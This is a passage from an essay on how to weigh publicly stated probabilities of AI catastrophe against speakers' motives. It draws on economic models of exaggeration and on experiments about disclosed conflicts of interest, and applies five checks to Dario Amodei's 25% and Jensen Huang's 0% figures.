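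The rule also prevents a speaker from persuading these listeners that her credence is above 50%, because she can't state a probability above 100%. A campaigner who believes 55% and one who believes 95% will both have to say 100%, so nobody will be able to tell them apart.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found the same pattern in a more general model, in which speakers want to seem to have more to report than they do, but lying also burdens them. The burden might be a fine, the effort of falsifying evidence or a bad conscience. Almost everyone claims more than the truth. Listeners expect this and correct for it, so on average the exaggeration doesn't fool them. Speakers bear the burden of lying and gain little from it, but they keep exaggerating because listeners would mark down an honest statement too. Speakers near the top of the scale have little room to exaggerate,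 so they cluster on the highest claims.

In Kartik's model, a stronger deterrent to lying brings people closer to the truth. When someone states a p(doom), the deterrent is mostly conscience. A speaker who feels strongly about honesty will therefore exaggerate less than others with the same motive, and a listener who applies the same discount to a whole group will be most unfair to her.

Listeners could avoid the 50% ceiling by halving the odds instead of the percentage. They would then read 99% as 98%. But they would also read an honest 20% (odds of 0.25) as about 11% (odds of 0.125), so speakers would still have an incentive to exaggerate. A campaigner would need to say only 33% for listeners to arrive at 20%.

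Any fixed discount also wrongly changes figures that the motive can't explain. In the salesman case, the listener should have reduced 25% to about 18% and left 10% and 1% alone. Likewise, if a campaigner who would benefit from a high figure says 1%, the listener has no reason to halve it to 0.5%.

Listeners' corrections can also lead executives to understate the danger. If listeners assume that AI companies understate it and double every executive's figure, an executive who believes 10% has to say 5% to convey that belief. Journalists who later learned what he thought would take this as proof that executives understate.

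Silence is harder to correct for, because nobody can prove what credence they hold. An executive who declines to give a number may be hiding a high one, may not have one, or may expect that people won't believe a low one. In markets where sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers can treat silence as a bad sign. The seller of the best product proves its quality, then the seller of the second best does, until only those with the worst products have any reason to keep quiet. If executives could prove their credences, those with the lowest would publish them to reassure people, and we could assume that the rest were more worried.

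### How well do people discount?

Experiments suggest that listeners correct for motives less skilfully than the models assume. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the bias. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write that if people were perfectly rational, advisers would probably need only to disclose their conflicts of interest, because the people they advise would discount their advice accordingly.

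They also found that disclosure can make the advice worse. Advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. They also expected people to discount their advice, which gave them a tactical reason to exaggerate. Our invented campaigner had the same incentive when everyone halved her figures. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers examined both reasons in further experiments.

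According to Sah (2012), even clearly biased advice tends to affect people's judgement, partly through anchoring, but some people discount it too heavily, and people vary a great deal in how much they discount it. Two people who know equally well that an executive owns shares may therefore reach very different conclusions about what he believes.

Other experiments, by Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt, suggest that disclosure does reduce bias when people learn how good the advice was and advisers can build a reputation. People get no such feedback on forecasts of extinction.

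These experiments didn't involve p(doom), and an adviser guessing a sum of money in a laboratory has less at stake than someone warning of a catastrophe. But the experiments give a listener a reason to write down his own estimate before hearing an expert's. Otherwise, he may later mistake the expert's number for his own starting point and discount from that.

### Five checks, applied to Amodei's 25%

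Most listeners will never know what share of speakers are sincere, so they can't repeat the salesman calculation for a real person. They can still ask five questions about a stated figure:

- What outcome does it cover, by what date, and on what conditions?
- Who was the audience, and has the speaker told another audience something different?
- What would the speaker have gained or lost by giving a higher or a lower figure?
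- Has the figure changed over time, and if so, did the speaker explain why?
- Is it an own-reasoning estimate or an all-things-considered one, and has the speaker given both?

In September 2025, Amodei said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly." His statement is a good test because both critics and supporters quote it.

Amodei's 25% referred to an outcome much broader than extinction, and he gave no deadline. Readers who take it as his probability that everyone dies have inflated his estimate themselves. The outcome is worth checking first, because a mistake about it can easily be larger than any reasonable allowance for motive.

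He made the statement publicly, so customers, investors, politicians and his own staff could all hear it. That makes it somewhat more credible than a private remark to any one of them. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed that two audiences can sometimes believe a speaker who addresses them together, even when neither would believe her in private, because a lie that helped her with one would hurt her with the other. A high figure might impress investors but frighten customers.

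He has reasons both to overstate the probability and to understate it. A high figure could help Anthropic with investors and regulators, but it could also bring costly restrictions. A very low figure would probably have lost him more respect among his staff than a high one. On balance, there is slight reason to suspect that he overstates it. A personal sacrifice that showed he believed the figure could reduce that suspicion, but running a successful AI company isn't one.

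His figures have been fairly consistent. The 25% is at the top of the 10% to 25% range he had given before. A year later he stopped giving an overall number, possibly for legal reasons as well as for clarity. Consistency is only modest evidence of sincerity, because someone who picked a number for effect could also keep repeating it.

Press reports of Amodei's 25% estimate don't show how far it already reflects his colleagues' views. An interviewer could settle this by asking, "What would you have said before you heard what your colleagues think?"

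Taken together, the answers suggest that Amodei probably thought the chance of a very bad outcome, broadly defined, was well above a few per cent. They don't justify much confidence that he believed 25% rather than 15%, and they give no reason to think he privately considered the risk negligible.

### Discounting both sides

A listener should ask the same questions about people whose figures he likes. Jensen Huang's 0%, for example, covers only the years to 2030, so someone could give that figure and still have a much higher one for the century. Huang's company also has an obvious interest in a low figure. A listener who discounts Amodei's 25% because of Amodei's business interests, but accepts Huang's 0% without question, is considering motives only when he dislikes the figure.

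The numbers from the salesman example can be applied to two speakers, one who says 25% and another who says 1%. In each case, the listener thinks there is a 30% chance that people like the speaker would give that figure whatever they believed, in the second case to reassure the public. He should expect the first speaker's credence to be about 18% and the second's to be about 7%, because allowing for motive moves both estimates towards 12%, the figure he would have expected before hearing either speaker.

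| Whom the listener discounts | First speaker's credence | Second speaker's credence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| both | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| only the one who says 25% | 18% | 1% | 9% |
| only the one who says 1% | 25% | 7% | 16% |

Two listeners who hear the same two statements could therefore arrive at averages of 9% and 16%, and both could truthfully say they had allowed for bias. A listener who discounts both speakers gets almost the same average as one who trusts both.

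A listener can treat speakers equally and still discount some estimates more than others, as long as the difference depends on what each speaker stands to gain. A chief executive with billions of dollars at stake deserves more suspicion than a retired professor, whichever of them gives the higher figure. It is easier to be fair if the listener decides how much to discount a speaker before hearing the number.
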